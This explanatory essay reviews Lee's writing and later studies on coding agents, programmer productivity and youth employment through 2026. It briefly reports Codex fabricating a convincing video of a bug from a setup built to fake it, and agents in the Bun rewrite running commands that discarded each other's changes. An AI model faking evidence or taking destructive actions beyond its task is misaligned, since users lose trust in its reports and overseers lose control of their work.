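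Lee's choice of groceries also made the case for computer-use agents look weaker than it was. In *Computer-use models will agentify the web, not APIs*, Batra (2026) points out that flight searches already have APIs, interfaces that let programs exchange data directly, but much of the web has none, including restaurant menus and school procurement records. Batra has an interest in such agents succeeding, but the examples are fair. A grocery store's website is built to make ordering quick for someone who knows what they want. Nobody has built an equivalent for comparing the purchasing records of 200 school districts, and a person who needs that comparison might be willing to wait 40 minutes for an agent to do it.

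## Lee on programmers' productivity and jobs, and the evidence to December 2026

Lee expects large software projects to keep needing programmers, but that doesn't settle how many programmers companies will hire or whether they will hire recent graduates. He started looking into this in the fall of 2024, after hearing that demand for entry-level programmers was plummeting. He took almost a year to publish an article and nearly published the opposite conclusion.

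### Jobs for young programmers

Lee (2025), in *New evidence strongly suggests AI is killing jobs for young programmers*, recounted a November 2024 call with Nicholas Bergson-Shilcock, chief executive of the Recurse Center, which helps programmers improve their skills and find employers. Bergson-Shilcock said the hiring market had been the worst since the center opened in 2011. He mainly blamed the interest rate increases of 2022 but thought AI was partly responsible, because startups that might once have hired three to five people were now hiring one or two.

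Lee couldn't find data to back this up, so he waited. By August 2025 Bergson-Shilcock was reporting "a big resurgence", and the Stanford economist Bharat Chandar had found significant job growth for programmers over the previous year. Lee was finishing an article that said AI probably wasn't driving the job losses when he noticed a newer paper by Chandar, Erik Brynjolfsson and Ruyu Chen, which led him to rewrite the article from scratch.

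The three economists used records from ADP, a payroll company. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could plausibly do, then tracked employment from November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed occupations had fallen 13% relative to the less exposed ones, after adjustment for company-wide shocks. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

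Lee's headline went further than his article. In the article, he wrote that the data didn't settle the debate and seemed "entirely consistent" with blaming AI, but one chart can be consistent with many explanations.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, extended the data to June 2026 and found that the gap had grown to 19%, from 15% a year earlier by the same measure. The original 13% was calculated differently. Employment of young workers fell about 11% in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew about 10% in the rest, which gives the 19% gap (0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.81).

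High interest rates look less likely as an explanation than they did in 2025, since the gap kept widening long after rates peaked. The gap also persists when the economists leave out technology firms and computer occupations, which makes a slump confined to the tech industry an unlikely cause but also means that the 19% is not a figure for programmers. The gap shrinks when they control for education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. The economists describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused. AI has probably contributed to the weak market for young programmers, but the study doesn't provide enough evidence to say it is "killing jobs".

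### The February 2026 article

By February 2026, public worry had spread well beyond recent graduates. Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, announced plans to lay off more than 4,000 people, 40% of its workforce, and said "intelligence tools" made smaller teams possible. The author Matt Shumer had written a viral post saying he could describe a program, leave his computer for four hours and come back to finished work that needed no corrections.

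Lee opened his February article with Block and then compared Shumer's description with the experience of the programmers and managers he interviewed. He found that Shumer exaggerated what agents could do from one prompt, but agreed with Shumer and Dorsey that "something big is happening".

Jim Muller, the former Google manager who compared Claude Code to a reckless and nutty junior engineer, writes software for two small companies he founded with his wife. He told Lee that the agent had dramatically increased his productivity anyway. Luu's *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* gives an example of how an unreliable agent can still save time. Luu asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex produced a video of the bug appearing that was convincing enough that a less experienced user might have accepted it,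 but the video came from an artificial setup built to fake the bug. Codex's next answer was correct, and Luu still considered the exercise "a huge time saver".

Lee also interviewed the manager of a team of 20 programmers at a non-profit. The manager estimated that coding agents had helped the team more than double its productivity in a year, though he also saw downsides. Lee noted that productivity here meant the number of pull requests per month.

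### Pull requests and releases

Counting pull requests has the same weakness as Anthropic's count of accepted changes, because a team can double the number it proposes without doubling what its users get. Programmers may also split their work into smaller pull requests, and somebody has to review each one.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how much of the extra code reaches users. The researchers followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and compared those who adopted an AI tool with similarly active developers from a year earlier. The table shows the increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a release is a version packaged for users. Autocomplete, the older kind of tool, suggests code as the programmer types.

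| Tool | Lines of code | Files changed | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +51% | +36% | +11% | +10% |
| Interactive coding agents | +741% | +187% | +109% | +65% | +20% |
| Claude Code alone | +981% | +288% | +199% | +146% | +29% |

The non-profit team's result looks ordinary compared with the last row. Developers who adopted Claude Code also more than doubled their pull requests, but their releases rose by only 29%. Adding up the effects of all the tools, including agents that work unattended, gives about 17 times as much code and 30% more releases.

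Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort, such as review. More code is a poor substitute for more review. If the output of one stage grows by a factor *A* and people put the same effort into the next stage, their best-fitting version has the next stage's output growing by

*G* = 1 / ∛(0.75/*A*³ + 0.25).

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, so the formula gives a 54% increase in files changed, close to the observed 51%. Even with unlimited code, the formula caps the increase at 59%. But interactive agents raised files changed by 187%, far past that ceiling, because they can edit files as well as write lines. The ceiling comes only from the stages that people still do themselves, and agents have been taking over more of them.

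These results come from public projects and from people who adopted the tools by the end of 2025. The developers weren't assigned tools at random, although adopting Docker, a popular non-AI tool, was followed by a much smaller rise in commits (23%). Releases are also a crude measure, since a release with ten new features counts the same as one with two. Still, the study is a good reason not to assume that developers who open twice as many pull requests are twice as productive.

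Demirer and colleagues also found that the number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026. The number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, so the extra apps had not brought in more users.

### Timing programmers with and without AI

The other approach is to time people at work. Between February and June 2025, the research group METR studied 16 experienced open-source developers, randomly deciding for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though according to Willison, the developers believed it had cut their time by 20%. Anthropic's engineers were estimating that same spring that their productivity had doubled, but METR's result is a reason to treat self-reports from that period with some suspicion.

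The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR 2026). Ten developers from the first study took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, and their confidence interval also included zero.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. For example, if a developer's tasks all take equally long without AI, and AI halves the time for half of them but makes no difference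 to the rest, the true saving is 25%. If the developer submits only the tasks AI doesn't speed up, the experiment will find no saving. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low.

Surveys tend to overstate the gains from AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers about their use of AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but said the value of their work had increased by a factor of only 1.4 to 2, depending on the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured gains, reported the smallest increases in value.

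From transcripts of seven employees' work with Claude Code, METR estimated that they finished their tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as an experienced engineer would have without AI. METR treats this as a soft upper bound on the gain in productivity. The speedup can exceed the gain in the value of their work because people choose tasks that suit the agent, including some they would otherwise skip, and because they also do other work. For example, an employee who codes four times as fast for half of an eight-hour day gets through 20 hours' worth of work, or 2.5 times as much as before. If every extra hour's worth of code brings an extra hour of meetings, the employee gets through only 1.6 times as much.

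Lee was probably right in February that AI was making programmers more productive, though nobody has shown that it doubled their useful output. Any estimate goes out of date quickly. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that models' abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

### Layoffs and hiring

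In June 2026 Lee shared *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), calling it "a much-needed corrective" to fears of large-scale layoffs. He doesn't seem to have published anything substantial about coding since August, so this appears to be his most recent public position on programmers' jobs. The essay describes software work as a sandwich in which engineers decide what to build, build it, and deliver it, which includes testing the result and answering for it. AI compresses the middle layer. The outer layers require people who understand the code and the business, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect them to remain human work even as the models improve.

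Part of their evidence is that coding never took up most of the job. Past studies put it at 9% to 61% of developers' time. They also cite Demirer and colleagues for eight times as much code and 30% more releases, but this combines two separate results. Users of interactive agents produced eight times as much code but made only 20% more releases, so the correct figure helps their case.

Narayanan and Kapoor dispute Dorsey's explanation of the layoffs at Block. The company had more than tripled its headcount during the pandemic and was under heavy financial pressure, and a data scientist there saw "very limited gains in productivity" from AI. In February, Lee had used the announcement to show that something was changing, though without endorsing Dorsey's explanation, and it now looks like a poor example.

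Narayanan and Kapoor found the same pattern elsewhere. New York State asks companies to tick a box if AI contributed to a mass layoff. By late May 2026 only one company had done so, covering 46 of about 25,000 workers. In a survey of more than 1,000 executives, 21% had made large job cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% had done so because of AI they were already using. Narayanan and Kapoor take this as a sign that executives believe misleading stories. That may be true, but people still lose their jobs when executives act on a mistaken forecast.

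None of this contradicts Lee's 2025 article, because a company can employ fewer young people without dismissing anyone. In an invented example, a company has 400 programmers. Each year ten programmers over 25 leave and it hires ten 22-year-olds, so 40 of its programmers are aged 22 to 25. If it starts hiring eight a year instead, after four years it will have 32 in that age group, a fall of 20%, and 392 in total, a fall of 2%, with no layoffs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline among young workers came mainly from reduced hiring, which New York's box for mass layoffs doesn't record.

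Companies also have reasons to cut junior rather than senior jobs. Dismissing experienced staff costs severance pay and loses people who know the system well enough to direct an agent. If Lee is right that expertise makes agents useful, that may partly explain why graduates are struggling.

Reduced hiring adds up over time. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Federal Reserve economists who found that employment of software engineers was still growing, but about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. After five years at that rate, the profession would be roughly 14% smaller than otherwise, although the estimate leaves out people who became self-employed.

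The sandwich argument better explains why some human work will remain than how much will. Narayanan and Kapoor say that when AI can make a decision, people move on to harder ones, but those might need fewer people. If each engineer ships twice as much, employment stays level only if customers want twice as much software. Narayanan and Kapoor expect demand to grow, as it has since 1950. The unused apps in the app stores suggest it may not grow enough, but they are limited evidence because most engineers work on in-house software at companies in other industries.

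### Who succeeds with an agent

Lee thinks directing an agent well takes expertise, and for software he means a programmer's expertise. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) supports the first claim more than the second. The company used a model to classify about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. A session counted as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests. Novices achieved this 15% of the time, and users rated intermediate or higher did so 28% to 33% of the time. When a session ran into trouble, 19% of novices gave up without any code, compared with 5% to 7% of the others. This resembles Lee's experience of repeatedly asking for the same repair.

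But Anthropic rated expertise in the task rather than in programming. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else, and managers did slightly better than software engineers. The five-point gap is small, given that Lee considers software professionals' skills essential.

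Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, had the model judge both expertise and success from the same transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. So a session that went badly could make its user look like a novice. Anthropic also couldn't see what happened to the code afterward. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a separate dataset, from developers who volunteered their sessions, in which vibe-coded commits introduced security vulnerabilities at nine times the rate of code written by people alone. An accountant's script could pass its tests and count as a success while containing such a vulnerability. Anthropic's results are therefore good evidence that non-programmers can build useful tools, but weak evidence that they can be responsible for production software.

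### Large projects

Some agents couldn't finish a small website for Lee in June 2025, but size alone is no longer much of an obstacle. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes converting Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript, from 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust, another programming language. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, did it in 11 days with Claude, and estimated that a small team would have needed a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. The Rust version does run, though. In July Willison found signs of it in the copy of Claude Code on his own computer.

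Sumner planned and supervised the translation. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, which produced a written guide. He tried the process on three files before attempting all 1,448. For each file, one agent wrote the new code and two others, which hadn't seen its reasoning, looked for mistakes. Early on, the agents disrupted each other's work by running commands that shelved or discarded changes, so he had the instructions rewritten to forbid those commands. For most of the 11 days he watched the output, and when something went wrong he fixed the process rather than the code.

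This fits Lee's picture of a programmer who works mainly in English. It fits less well with the review that Aaron Votre described to him in 2025, because nobody could carefully read a million new lines in that time. Sumner relied on the reviewing agents and on an existing set of tests with about a million checks. Converting a program also suits agents unusually well, because the old version shows nearly everything the new one should do, a reference that a team building something new doesn't have. The agents didn't replace the small team, because Sumner considered a year without improvements for users unrealistic and wouldn't have attempted the rewrite by hand.

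OpenAI's results are more mixed. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that success depended heavily on the kind of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run, but failed at 75% of those that involved complex code for running models. Since the overall completion rate doubled in seven months, it would be unwise to assume that the 75% failure rate will stay where it is. These jobs are still much smaller than Bun, and OpenAI has some of the best models and most experienced users anywhere. On tasks lasting four to eight hours, more than half of the agents' successes needed a person to step in at least once, according to Fortune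 (2026).
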